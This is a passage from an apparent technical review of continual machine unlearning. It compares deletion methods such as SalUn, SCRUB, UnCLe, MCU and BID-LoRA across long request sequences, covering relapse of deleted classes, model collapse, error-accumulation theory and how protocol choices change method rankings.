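| Gradient ascent (raising the error on the clause) | 46% | 0.000–0.002 |
| Task vector (subtracting the weight change that strengthens the clause) | 83% | 0.004–0.017 |
| Distillation (training a student without the clause) | 0% | 0.99–1.01 |

A distance of 0 means the weights have the same pattern as before, and 1 means the two patterns are unrelated. Gradient ascent and task vectors left the original pattern almost intact. After a task-vector erasure, later training moved the weights almost entirely along the line of the erasure, even though it used no examples of the erased clause. Random drift would not do this consistently. It probably happens because the clauses depend on one another's encoding, so restoring the best weights for one also helps restore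 the rest. These networks are tiny, but the result fits Knowledge Swapping, where learning birds brought back five deleted classes.

Later deletions, like new learning, can bring back what a model had forgotten. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, deleted five ImageNet classes in turn from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They represented each deletion as a list of weight changes. If one deletion raises a weight and another lowers it, adding the two lists cancels part of both changes.

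For each weight, CATA finds the direction of change that dominates across all deletions so far and averages only the changes in that direction. Accuracy on the first deleted class stayed at 0% with CATA, but rose from 0% to 16% by step 5 with a plain average of the same changes.

This comparison doesn't prove that conflict was the cause, because a plain average over five deletions also dilutes each one, whereas CATA divides only by the number of changes it keeps for each weight. Dilution would explain why the newest deletion was weak too. The fifth class was still at 34% under the plain average, compared with 2% under CATA.

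In *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) saw forgotten classes return over much longer runs of deletions. When they used SalUn to remove Tiny-ImageNet classes one by one, most of the classes removed from about the 35th to the 60th deletion were well forgotten at first, but the model recognised them again later.

Their theory treats each deletion as a multiplication. For a linear model, the weights follow $\theta_t = \mathbf{A}_t\theta_{t-1}-\mathbf{c}_t$, with

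$$\mathbf{A}_t=\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{M}^F_t-\lambda\mathbf{M}^R_t.$$

The forget data determine $\mathbf{M}^F_t$, the retain data determine $\mathbf{M}^R_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the emphasis on retention. Suppose all deletions share certain directions in weight space, and the forget data outweigh the retain data by at least $\rho>0$ in those directions. Then $k$ deletions multiply any component in those directions by at least $(1+\rho)^k$.

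Shi and colleagues argue that a model must offset this growth to keep working. It can make smaller changes in the shared directions, which makes later deletions less effective, or it can make opposing changes, which partly undo earlier deletions. They did find updates alternating in sign around the classes that returned. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the offsetting will happen, and without it the weights keep growing and the model fails altogether.

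SAFER's defence is to forget by a wide margin. A classifier gives each class a score $\ell$ and picks the highest. For an image whose deleted class is $y$, Park and colleagues define the margin as

$$\mathrm{UM}=\ell_y-\max_{k\ne y}\ell_k.$$

The model misclassifies a forget image whenever the margin is negative, so forget accuracy is the same at −0.1 and −10. But at −0.1, a slight change at the next step can make the model predict the deleted class again. SAFER trains the model to give forget images random probabilities over the retain classes and zero for the original class, which pushes the margin well below zero.

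Their CIFAR-100 ablation, which removes parts of the method, gives the clearest contrast with a one-step test. The numbers are tug-of-war scores, where 1 means the unlearned model has the same accuracies as a retrained model.

| Version of SAFER | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact classes only | 0.869 | 0.605 | 0.462 |
| Compact and separated classes | 0.986 | 0.864 | 0.394 |
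| Compact and separated classes, plus negative margin | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.998 |

The last two versions, which differ in the negative margin, score 0.005 apart after one step and 0.60 apart after three. A researcher who saw only the one-step scores might reasonably drop the margin to simplify the method. The score multiplies several accuracies together, so it can't show whether the weaker version regained deleted classes or lost retained ones.

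SAFER doesn't prevent reversal everywhere. In the age-group test, it came close to the retrained model after step 1, but after step 3 its accuracy on everyone deleted earlier was 78.65%, compared with 66.80% for the retrained model. The model can't just suppress an age group that other people still belong to. The tug-of-war score fell from 0.962 to 0.809 over three steps, although it stayed above 0.8 when the test ran for five steps.

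### Collapse that looks like forgetting

SCRUB's low relapse on Permuted-MNIST came from a model that had stopped working, and Adhikari and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet results show the same pattern. SCRUB has the lowest relapse there, at 0.74, and 10.00% accuracy on deleted tasks, but its retain accuracy is 19.48%, not far above guessing.

The model was trained on five of the six remaining tasks after the final deletion, so earlier damage to old tasks can't explain the low score. SCRUB's network had largely lost the ability to learn, so it couldn't relearn the deleted tasks either. Collapse also improves average spill, because a deletion can't do much harm to tasks already at 10%. The three runs had a standard deviation of 15.4 points, so at least one probably kept some ability to learn.

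SCRUB doesn't always behave this way. In Park and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, which provides all the retain data and has no learning steps, SCRUB finished with 78.03% retain accuracy and almost no reversal. SSD was the method that collapsed in their face test. Its forget accuracy was 0% at every step, for both new and earlier deletions, but its retain accuracy fell from 85.49% to 23.22% to 1.98%. In a one-step test, SSD would have looked like a usable method with perfect forgetting.

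A model's collapse can look like successful forgetting, as it did when Lin and colleagues used gradient ascent on the larger CLIP model in their experiments. Accuracy on the fifth class to be forgotten started at 88% and fell to 0% after three other classes were deleted, two steps before its own deletion. At its own deletion step, accuracy was 2%, which looks like a success, but accuracy on the retain classes had by then fallen from about 72% to 6%.

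A collapsed model can also appear to relapse. With a method called LIP on the smaller CLIP model, accuracy after the first deletion was 0% on all five target classes and below 1% overall. At step 5, accuracy on the first deleted class rose to 74%, higher than its original 64%, while overall accuracy was 0.09%. Since 74% of one class in a thousand is 0.074% of all images, that class accounts for most of the correct answers. The model had probably started giving that class's label to a large share of images, whatever they showed.

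Generative models have even more ways to pass a deletion test by producing useless output. Lee and colleagues count a deletion as successful if a classifier doesn't recognise the unwanted concept in the generated picture, so a meaningless picture also counts. *CURaTE* (2026) shows language models producing no text at all after ten rounds of gradient-based deletion, and *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports rapid losses within 25 deletions, although a single deletion had minimal impact. Low forget accuracy is therefore weak evidence of successful deletion unless the same model still recognises what it should.

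### Does deletion make later updates easier or harder?

Repeated deletion can also help a model. On Tiny-ImageNet, the tasks that UnCLe kept to the end averaged 55.24%, compared with 50.47% for the same tasks in a hypernetwork that only learned. On CIFAR-100 the averages were 62.65% and 60.51%, and on the two easier datasets they barely differed.

Adhikari and colleagues conclude that deleting old tasks frees capacity for new ones. The task sequence fits this explanation. The learning-only model had to preserve 18 tasks by the end, while UnCLe never held more than nine at once. Five of the six tasks compared were the last to be learned, when the learning-only model already had to preserve at least 13 others.

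However, the gain may come from no longer protecting old tasks rather than from resetting them to noise. Two other versions of the hypernetwork did slightly better than UnCLe on the remaining tasks. One leaves deletion to ordinary catastrophic forgetting and scored 57.53%, though it still had 54.31% accuracy on the deleted tasks. The other only swaps the deleted task's code for a random one and scored 56.50%. But on CIFAR-100, the version without active deletion did no better than learning alone. The standard deviations on Tiny-ImageNet are between two and four points where the researchers report them, so a gain of under five points over three runs is suggestive at best.

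Shi and colleagues, whose models only delete, found the opposite effect on deletion itself, with later deletions working less well than earlier ones. When each step removed a random 1% of the Tiny-ImageNet training images, accuracy on the last forget set was about 33.2% higher than when the same methods deleted a single set from a fresh model. The weight updates also shrank over the sequence.

Accuracy on randomly chosen deleted images is a doubtful measure of forgetting. As in the age-group test, a model retrained without those images would still classify many of them correctly, so a rise in accuracy could even bring the unlearned model closer to the retrained one. The runs that delete whole classes are more convincing. Several methods brought accuracy close to 0% when deleting a single class, but accuracy on deleted classes rose as deletions accumulated.

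Shi and colleagues call the problem universal, but it could not be observed in some methods on CIFAR-100 because those methods lost too much general accuracy or deleted too little even in a single step.

These findings are compatible because UnCLe's gain is in learning after a deletion, while the loss that Shi and colleagues describe is in deleting again after earlier deletions. A sliding-window test measures both abilities at every step. BID-LoRA's deletion showed no sign of weakening over six steps on CIFAR-100. BID-LoRA's accuracy on new classes rose on CIFAR-100 but fell on faces, so there is no consistent evidence that learning became easier or harder.

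## Do results from a few steps hold over long sequences?

Rachapudi and colleagues chose their protocol partly to test BID-LoRA's longevity. But six steps are too few to show whether the damage from repeated updates stays limited. If it doesn't, results from the first six steps won't predict performance at the sixtieth.

### What would justify extrapolation

Let $e_t$ be the accuracy that a model has lost by step $t$. As a simple model, suppose that each step causes a new loss $a$ and multiplies the existing loss by a factor $c$:

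$$e_t = c\,e_{t-1} + a.$$

If $c$ is below 1, later updates repair part of the earlier damage, and the total loss cannot exceed $a/(1-c)$. If $c$ is 1, the losses add up. If $c$ is above 1, each further update does more harm to a damaged model, so the losses accelerate. In the table, $a$ differs between the three cases so that each loses exactly three points over six steps.

| Pattern | $c$ | $a$ | Lost after 3 steps | 6 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
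|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 0.8 | 0.81 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Adds up | 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 15 | 50 |
| Accelerates | 1.1 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 64 | everything |

BID-LoRA's overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about half a point per step, which fits all three rows. Halfway through the six steps, the patterns in those rows differ by only 0.7 points. That difference would be too small to distinguish from noise, given that BID-LoRA's gap to the oracle widened by 2.4 points in the last step alone.

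A short test can also miss a loss altogether. If a method loses 0.1 points per step, the total after six steps is 0.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from random variation in a single run. At the same rate, the total after 100 steps is ten points.

Extrapolation would therefore need either evidence that the loss per step clearly shrinks over many steps or a mathematical reason for $c$ to be below 1. Even a clearly shrinking loss could mislead, because real models don't have to follow a smooth curve.

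### One hundred deletions

In *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) ran 100 deletion steps on two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The data describe 1,000 invented people, half in medical reports and half in labour contracts. The researchers first trained each model on images of these documents so that it knew the private details. Each step then deleted seven people's details, for a total of 700 people.

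Most questions are multiple-choice and ask for details such as a person's salary or diagnosis. The model answers some with the full document in view, some with the relevant field blacked out, and some from text alone. The blacked-out version is the better test of memory because the model can't read the answer from the image.

After every ten steps, the researchers also measure accuracy on 180 people the model should still know (retain accuracy) and on general image questions from an unrelated public dataset. Another language model scores the fluency of written answers from 0 (unreadable) to 2 (natural). At every step, the unlearning methods get data on people the model should remember, so any fall in retain accuracy happens despite this help.

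Two of the six methods failed within ten steps. Gradient ascent, which only raises the model's error on the people it should forget, cut Qwen's general accuracy from 76.8% to 24.3% in one step. NPO, which lowers the probability of the original answers relative to a reference model, looked harmless after one step, with 75.9% general accuracy. By step 10 it had no valid results on either model, because training had become unstable or the model had collapsed.

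The table gives general accuracy for three methods that lasted longer. GA-Diff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the people to keep. MANU switches off neurons associated with the people to delete, and MMUnlearner uses an unlearning objective designed for multimodal models.

| Method and model | Before | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
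| GA-Diff, Qwen | 76.8 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| GA-Diff, LLaVA | 69.3 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.5 | 63.6 |
| MANU, Qwen | 76.8 | 67.9 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| MANU, LLaVA | 69.3 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| MMUnlearner, Qwen | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 74.3 | 68.0 |
| MMUnlearner, LLaVA | 69.3 | 67.4 | 61.7 | 58.8 | 53.4 | 12.1 |

MANU shows most clearly why extrapolating from early steps is unreliable. On Qwen, its general accuracy fell 3.5 points between steps 1 and 20. A straight line through those two results predicts about 59% at step 50, but the actual figure was 10.3%. On LLaVA, general accuracy rose by two points before it collapsed. MANU would have looked stable by this measure in a test three times as long as BID-LoRA's.

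Other measures did give some warning. On Qwen, MANU's accuracy on image questions about people the model should still know fell from 71.5% to 59.8% between steps 10 and 20. The fluency of its answers about these people fell from 1.70 at step 10 to 1.32 at step 20, 0.64 at step 30 and 0.17 at step 40. So a short test is more useful if it measures several abilities, including some that the method doesn't explicitly protect.

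On LLaVA, MMUnlearner's general accuracy fell from 53.4% to 12.1% between steps 50 and 100, while its accuracy on image questions about people the model was meant to remember rose from 54.0% to 57.3%. The method trains on data about those people at every step, which probably protected that knowledge while the rest of the model deteriorated. Retain accuracy is also a weak measure of general ability for BID-LoRA, because its replay buffer contains examples of every retain class.

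Extrapolating from early steps can also be too pessimistic. With GA-Diff on Qwen, accuracy on image questions about people to keep fell by more than a point per step over the first 20 steps, from 81.8% to 60.0%, but by only 2.3 points in total between steps 50 and 100. But deletion weakened over the same period, as accuracy on text questions about the people to delete rose from 45.8% to 66.7%, almost the same as the 67.5% for people to keep.

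Wang, Mei and colleagues add two measures for whole sequences. If $R_b$ is retain accuracy on questions with the answer blacked out after batch $b$ (ten steps), and there are $B$ batches, their retain stability rate is

$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=2}^{B}\big|R_b - R_{b-1}\big|.$$

MANU's rate improves from 11.42 after 50 steps to 5.12 after 100 (lower is better) because the model had already collapsed, which left its retain accuracy very stable. Multiplying each rate by the number of changes it averages gives a total movement in retain accuracy of 45.7 points over the first five batches and 46.1 over all ten, so it barely moved in the second half. MMUnlearner's total movement was 10.5 points in the first half and about 51 in the second, so its results became much less steady as deletions accumulated.

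The other measure, forgetting rebound, is the average of $\max(0, H_b - H_{b-1})$, where $H_b$ is accuracy on everyone deleted earlier. It counts only rises in accuracy, so unlike relapse it doesn't penalise a model for forgetting someone late. MMUnlearner's rebound grew from 1.95 after 50 steps to 5.45 after 100. This may overstate how much knowledge returned, because the group of deleted people grows with each batch. If the newest members were poorly deleted, average accuracy rises even if the model regains no knowledge of the others.

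The results for a sixth method, KL-Min, are hard to interpret. It penalises changes to the model's outputs about people it should still remember. On Qwen, its retain accuracy on image questions fell to 13.8% by step 50. The main table marks its results at step 100 as unavailable or invalid, but a different table lists 68.5% general accuracy at that step.

### Merging separate deletions

If each update damages the model that the next one starts from, one remedy is to start every update from the original model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, using the same benchmark, which several of them helped to build. Their method, MCU, trains a separate low-rank adapter for each request and then merges all the adapters trained so far into one. Before merging, it keeps only the main directions of each adapter, scales down unusually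 large components and adjusts directions that would cancel one another.

The table gives accuracy on image questions, with the people to delete first and the people to keep second.

| Method | Qwen, step 50 | Qwen, step 100 | LLaVA, step 50 | LLaVA, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 89.0 / 88.6 | 89.1 / 88.1 | 67.4 / 68.0 | 65.8 / 67.2 |
| GA-Diff | 15.2 / 47.8 | 25.3 / 45.5 | 38.5 / 42.7 | 34.2 / 41.2 |
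| MANU | 23.9 / 25.5 | 21.8 / 25.2 | 24.4 / 24.1 | 24.2 / 23.8 |
| MMUnlearner | 39.0 / 46.6 | 33.3 / 42.7 | 35.7 / 54.0 | 32.5 / 57.3 |
| MCU | 31.4 / 85.4 | 28.7 / 75.6 | 25.3 / 67.4 | 24.4 / 60.6 |

MANU has the lowest forget accuracy at step 100 on both models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to general degradation, and the results support this explanation. MANU's accuracies are all close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and they are nearly the same for people to delete and people to keep. On Qwen, the two accuracies on image questions were already nearly the same at step 20, before the collapse (60.0% and 59.8%), so MANU had not removed details of the people to delete from these answers any more than details of the people to keep.

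MCU is much more selective. Its adapters come from GA-Diff, so comparing it with ordinary GA-Diff gives some idea of how much harm chaining causes. When the researchers added up 50 separately trained adapters without MCU's adjustments, Qwen had 80.7% accuracy on the people to keep, compared with 47.8% after 50 chained updates. But deletion was weaker, with 47.9% accuracy on the people to delete instead of 15.2%. MCU's adjustments then improved both results. Lee and colleagues found a similar advantage when they deleted concepts together instead of one after another.

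Merging doesn't prevent accuracy from falling over long sequences, though. MCU's retain accuracy on Qwen stayed fairly steady from step 20 to step 50 but fell nearly ten points by step 100.

The method also has to keep the original model, which still contains what it learned about everyone, because every new adapter starts from it. A company with a legal duty to delete someone's data might not be allowed to keep that model.

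In one experiment, Wang, Zhang and colleagues left out the adapter for one group, merged the others and found that the model still partly forgot the omitted group. They treat this as useful transfer between deletions. But if the people in that group had never asked for deletion, the model would have forgotten information it should have kept.

### Deleting many times is different from replacing many times

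ICU-Bench has more than 16 times as many steps as the BID-LoRA test, but its turnover is zero because no new people are added. Much of the research on language models defines continual unlearning this way. *ICCU* (2026), for example, describes it as a series of data sets to forget, collected into periodic rounds, with no learning in between.

Other deletion-only tests are shorter. In the GS-LoRA test of Zhao and colleagues, the model forgets 80 of 100 people in four steps. ICU-Bench removes a similar share, 70%, but over 100 updates, so the two tests strain a method in different ways. Lee and colleagues' image generator broke down after 12 chained deletions, and *FIT to Forget* reported rapid losses in language models within 25. These results show that damage can accumulate well beyond the first few steps, but how many steps a model can take before it breaks down depends on the model, the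 method and the size of each deletion.

None of these results transfers directly to a sliding window, because the learning steps could improve or worsen the outcome. New training can repair damage, as when a replay buffer restored some lost accuracy in Adhikari and colleagues' runs. It can also bring back deleted classes, as in Knowledge Swapping. The number of items a model must retain also shrinks when it only deletes, but stays constant in a sliding window.

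No published test seems to have around 100 steps with new learning at each. UnCLe's longest run has 30 requests. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to continuous replacement. Its model learns a new CIFAR-100 task at each of 30 steps and deletes earlier tasks along the way.

TinyImageNet's 200 classes are enough for a 100-step sliding-window test with a 30-class window and a stride of one, which needs only 130. That test would replace the whole window about 3.3 times, compared with twice in the BID-LoRA test. With a stride of ten, it would need 1,030 classes.

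Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, describe a method intended for long use, with learning and deletion throughout a system's lifetime. It gives every weight two scores, one for its importance to the data to keep and one for its importance to the data to delete, and uses them to divide the network into four zones:

- Weights important only for retention stay frozen while the model learns new tasks.
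- Weights important only for the forget data return to random values, and new tasks can then use them.
- Weights important for both change in a direction that raises the error on the forget data but, to a first approximation, leaves the error on the retain data alone.
- The remaining weights are free for new learning.

One of its runs has five tasks. The model deletes a class after the third task, and the researchers check that class again at the end. This can show whether two more rounds of learning bring the class back, but it tests only one deletion, not repeated cycles of deleting and learning.

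The method's design gives two reasons to doubt that its results would hold over much longer sequences. Vahedifar and colleagues report that about 90% of the weights remain free after the final task on all three benchmarks. But the thresholds between zones are quantiles, so the researchers' settings largely determine this share in advance, and a nearly full network could produce the same figure. The researchers also argue that each deletion frees capacity for new tasks, but only 0.06% of weights are important for the forget data alone, so the gain per deletion must be small.

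The other doubt concerns the shared weights. If $g_f$ is the gradient of the forget error and $g_r$ that of the retain error, the method moves these weights in the direction

$$g_f - \frac{\langle g_f, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r,$$

which removes the part of the change that would affect the retain error (the actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator). As Vahedifar and colleagues acknowledge, this protection is local: it holds for one small step at a time and only approximately. The small errors it ignores could still add up over 100 deletions.

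### What theory guarantees

Mathematical guarantees for long sequences mostly rely on making $c$ smaller than 1. They usually assume a strongly convex loss, as Woźniak and colleagues do, so that training pulls two models towards the same point. If each gradient descent step multiplies the distance between them by $q<1$, then $K$ steps multiply it by $q^K$.

The Descent-to-Delete algorithm (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2021) uses this idea. After each deletion request, it runs gradient descent on the remaining data, then adds random noise to hide what is left of the deleted data. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, point out that the algorithm needs more and more gradient steps as requests accumulate, unless it keeps a hidden copy of the model without the noise. That copy can leak deleted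 records into later models.

Benarroch and colleagues trace the growth in required noise and performance loss to the usual standard of comparison, a model retrained without any of the deleted data. After 50 people have left the office, that model's training data differ from the original by 50 people, and the certificate has to cover all of them at once. They instead compare the system after the fiftieth departure with one that never enrolled the fiftieth person but processed the other 49 departures in the same way. They prove that with this standard and a fixed number of gradient steps per deletion, both the required noise and the performance loss stay bounded, however many requests arrive.

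This kind of result would justify extrapolation, but each person gets a separate certificate, and the certificates don't combine into a guarantee that the model resembles one retrained without all 50. The guarantee also requires that people leave independently of one another. If a team resigns together, the system has to treat the team as a single request or certify its members jointly. The proof covers only deletion and only smooth, strongly convex losses, so it doesn't apply to the deep networks in the sliding-window test.

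Hu and colleagues include learning. Their model learns each new task by minimising its error plus a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2$, for moving away from the previous weights $w_{t-1}$. Let $F(w)$ be the average expected loss on the tasks that should remain, $\tilde w$ the published model and $w^*$ the model retrained on those tasks alone. The model's excess risk, meaning how much worse it is than the best possible model, then splits into two parts:

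$$F(\tilde w) - \min_w F(w) = \underbrace{F(\tilde w) - F(w^*)}_{\text{unlearning error}} + \underbrace{F(w^*) - \min_w F(w)}_{\text{learning error}}.$$

The full definition averages over random data and noise. A large penalty $\lambda$ helps the model remember old tasks but also preserves the influence of the tasks it should delete, so the best $\lambda$ for one part of the split can be poor for the other.

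The theory assumes that the loss changes by at most a constant $L$ times the change in the weights, that its curvature stays between $\mu$ and $M$, and that the weights stay within $r$ of their starting point. It allows $\mu$ to be negative, so the loss needn't be convex. But old influence is guaranteed to fade only if $\mu$ is positive, which makes $\rho = \lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$ less than 1.

The simplest method they analyse leaves deletion to ordinary forgetting and adds enough noise to cover the remaining difference from retraining. Their bound on that difference is

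$$\|w_t - w_t^*\| \le \frac{L}{\lambda}\sum_{s\ \text{deleted}}\rho^{\,m_s},$$

where $m_s$ is the number of retained tasks that the model learned after task $s$. In a sliding window of $W$ tasks, $m_s$ equals $W$ for every deleted task, because the oldest always leave first. After $D$ deletions the bound is therefore $(L/\lambda)\,D\rho^W$, which grows in a straight line. Since the noise is proportional to the bound, the published model would get steadily noisier.

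Under the same assumptions, the actual difference stays within a fixed limit if $\mu$ is positive, however many steps are run. The retrained model is still at its starting point when the current window begins, so the two models are at most $r$ apart. They then learn the same $W$ tasks, and each task multiplies the distance between them by at most $\rho$, so the final difference can't exceed $r\rho^W$. The difference may still be large for a short window. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the limit is $0.51r$ for a window of three tasks, like the three groups of ten classes in the BID-LoRA test, and about $0.001r$ for a window of 30.

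Hu and colleagues also adapt a more accurate method, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how later training would have gone without the deleted task. Its error bound gains an extra term whenever a deletion request targets a task that the model learned before the previous deletion. This happens at almost every step of a sliding window, so sliding windows are among the harder cases for the method.

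In their 30-task experiment, the final weights were about 0.009 away from those of the retrained model with the curvature method and 0.084 away with ordinary forgetting. Retraining took more than three times as long as either method. These results are encouraging, but the model was a pretrained network with a small trainable classifier of about 420,000 weights on top. If the layers underneath stay fixed, later learning can't alter the features that the classifier relies on. Xing and colleagues attributed the return of deleted classes to such changes in the features.

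## How do protocol choices change which method wins?

The leader of the six-step test changed with the stopping point. Even two tests of the same length can produce different winners, because they may differ in the order of requests, what each request deletes, how the classes are grouped, how much data is replayed, which model they start from and what they compare the results with.

### The last request

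Adhikari and colleagues ran the same three random sequences of 15 requests on CIFAR-100 and Permuted-MNIST. In the first and third sequences, the model learns ten tasks and deletes five of them, but the first ends with a learning request and the third with a deletion request. The table gives average accuracy on the five remaining tasks, where guessing would score 10%.

| Method | CIFAR-100, ends with learning | CIFAR-100, ends with deletion | Permuted-MNIST, ends with learning | Permuted-MNIST, ends with deletion |
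|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 62.91 | 62.47 | 93.35 | 93.49 |
| CLPU | 63.10 | 61.23 | 91.73 | 91.72 |
| UnCLe | 62.65 | 58.15 | 96.87 | 96.98 |
| SalUn | 66.56 | 57.92 | 92.39 | 82.40 |
| JiT | 65.94 | 55.19 | 86.93 | 34.45 |
| BadTeacher | 61.75 | 52.76 | 92.17 | 79.56 |
| GKT | 57.05 | 11.91 | 89.77 | 12.80 |
| SSD | 43.27 | 10.00 | 86.32 | 9.90 |
| SCRUB | 29.45 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 9.97 |

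GKT and SSD look usable after the first sequence but are close to chance after the third. Replay during the next learning request normally repairs some of the damage from their deletions, but when a sequence ends with a deletion, no repair happens before accuracy is measured. The 5-Tasks results fit this explanation, because all three sequences end with a deletion and both methods finish each one with accuracy between 8% and 13%. CLPU's accuracy barely changes, because deleting one of its separate networks can't harm the rest.

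The stronger methods also rank differently in the two sequences. On CIFAR-100, SalUn beat UnCLe by about four points after the first sequence, but UnCLe led by 0.23 points after the third. The two methods were effectively tied after the third sequence, since the standard deviation across UnCLe's three runs was 6.09 points.

The sequences differ in other ways too. They share only three of their five remaining tasks, and the third sequence ends by deleting the first task the model learned. Harder tasks probably don't explain the drop, because retraining scores almost the same in both cases. A cleaner test would swap the last two requests in the third sequence, deleting task 7 before learning task 9 instead of after. The model would finish with the same five tasks either way.

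Every BID-LoRA step in the sliding-window test includes some repair of this kind, but Rachapudi and colleagues don't say whether the competing methods learned or deleted first within a step. This order could determine whether a method like GKT looks competitive or broken.

### Whole tasks, single classes and mislabelled images

Huang and colleagues compared requests to delete whole tasks with requests to delete individual classes. The table gives the worst-case unlearning accuracy from this comparison (lower is better). NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget data with ordinary training on the rest. L2UL guides deletion with images altered to mislead the model.

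| Method | CIFAR-10, whole tasks | CIFAR-10, classes, order 1 | CIFAR-10, classes, order 2 | TinyImageNet, classes, order 1 | TinyImageNet, classes, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 10.04 | 20.20 | 17.26 | 21.60 | 40.80 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 2.40 | 7.92 | 12.00 | 12.80 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22.40 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 12.80 | 11.60 |
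| L2UL | 0.00 | 16.23 | 7.36 | 24.80 | 10.80 |
| UniCLUN | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.80 | 19.60 |
| UG-CLU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.40 |

With whole-task deletion, every method except plain fine-tuning reaches 0%, so the test can't rank them. The methods differ when the model must delete one class from a task and keep the other. Apart from plain fine-tuning, L2UL does worst in the first CIFAR-10 order, at 16.23%. However, the continual-learning method paired with L2UL also changed between the two tests, from ER-ACE to a combination of replay and EWC, so the switch from deleting whole tasks to deleting single classes may not be the only cause.

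SalUn and L2UL swap ranks between the two TinyImageNet orders, even though the partners stay the same. In the first order, SalUn deletes perfectly and L2UL leaves 24.80%. In the second, SalUn leaves 22.40% and L2UL leaves 10.80%. Both methods have standard deviations of 0.2 points or less over five trials, so random variation in training can't explain the reversal.

The two sequences differ in more than order. In the first, the model deletes classes one at a time, soon after learning them. For example, it deletes class 20 right after learning the batch of classes 20–39. In the second, it deletes groups of classes drawn from several earlier batches, such as classes 7, 34, 58 and 83 together. The reversal could come from the size of the groups, the age of the classes or the particular classes chosen.

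UG-CLU has the lowest or joint lowest unlearning accuracy in every column, and its predictions are the closest to the oracle's in every test. Changing the requests mostly affected the ranking of the methods below it.

Some methods don't work under every protocol. Under whole-task deletion, CLPU-DER++ was the second closest to the oracle, after UG-CLU, but it is missing from the class-level results because it can't delete part of a task.

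Huang and colleagues also tested forgetting individual images rather than whole classes. They gave some training images in each task the wrong labels, then asked the model to forget those images without telling it the right ones. A good method should stop giving the wrong labels and start giving the right ones. SCRUB, which had deleted whole tasks completely, still gave the wrong label for 12.04% of the images. SalUn cut this to 2.72% but gave the right label for only 65.48%, compared with 72.40% for NegGrad+, 78.36% for UG-CLU and 95.2% for the oracle. They attribute SalUn's weakness to its use of random labels, which replace one piece of false information with another.

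### Which classes arrive together

A sliding window fixes the order in which groups leave, but the experimenter still chooses the classes in each group. If Rachapudi and colleagues kept CIFAR-100's alphabetical numbering, the similarity between the leaving, staying and arriving classes depends on how their names are spelled. Step 4 would delete "fox" while adding "porcupine", "possum" and "raccoon", which the dataset puts in the same broad category as "fox". Step 5 would delete "maple tree" but keep "oak tree", "palm tree" and "pine tree".

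Research on class-incremental learning, where the model only adds classes, shows how much class order can matter. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divided the first six CIFAR-100 classes into three tasks of two, which gives 90 possible orders, few enough to test them all. They compared the results with the usual practice of sampling three random orders.

| Method | Lowest of 90 orders | Highest of 90 orders | Lowest of 3 random orders |
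|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.50 | 39.00 | 26.17 |
| DER | 16.83 | 45.50 | 24.17 |
| L2P | 71.83 | 92.50 | 83.83 |
| EASE | 95.33 | 95.83 | 95.50 |
| RanPAC | 98.50 | 98.83 | 98.67 |

For EWC, DER and L2P, the choice of order moves final accuracy by 20 points or more. Three random orders also give the wrong answer about which of EWC and DER has the better worst case. (DER adds a new feature extractor for each task and is a different method from DER++.)

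One hundred classes can be split into ten ordered tasks of ten in about $10^{92}$ ways. The BID-LoRA test, which sorts 90 classes into nine groups of ten with ten left over, has the same number of possible orders, but the published results cover one of them.

Lai and colleagues found that, for most methods, accuracy was higher when consecutive tasks were more alike. For $N$ classes in $K$ tasks, with $C_i$ the classes in task $i$, they score an order by

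$$\mathcal{S} = \frac{K}{(K-1)N}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\ \sum_{c\in C_i}\ \sum_{c'\in C_{i+1}} \mathrm{Sim}(c,c').$$

The similarity $\mathrm{Sim}$ comes from CLIP's representations of the class names. An order with a low score puts similar classes in the same task, such as apples with pears, so the model has to change more between tasks. The proposed protocol, EDGE, tests one order with a very high score, one with a very low score and one chosen at random. On the six-class problem, EDGE found EWC's worst result exactly. But for DER, its lowest result was 26.35%, almost ten points above the true minimum and slightly further from it than the random sample's lowest.

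Two other studies reached similar conclusions by grouping CIFAR-100 classes by the dataset's 20 broad categories. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) reports that a method called LwF forgets markedly more with this grouping than with alphabetical or random orders. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) also found that accuracy can be much lower when classes are ordered by meaning. The theory in *Order-Robust Class Incremental Learning* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2025) also supports this, showing that a model is less sensitive to order when dissimilar classes are put together.

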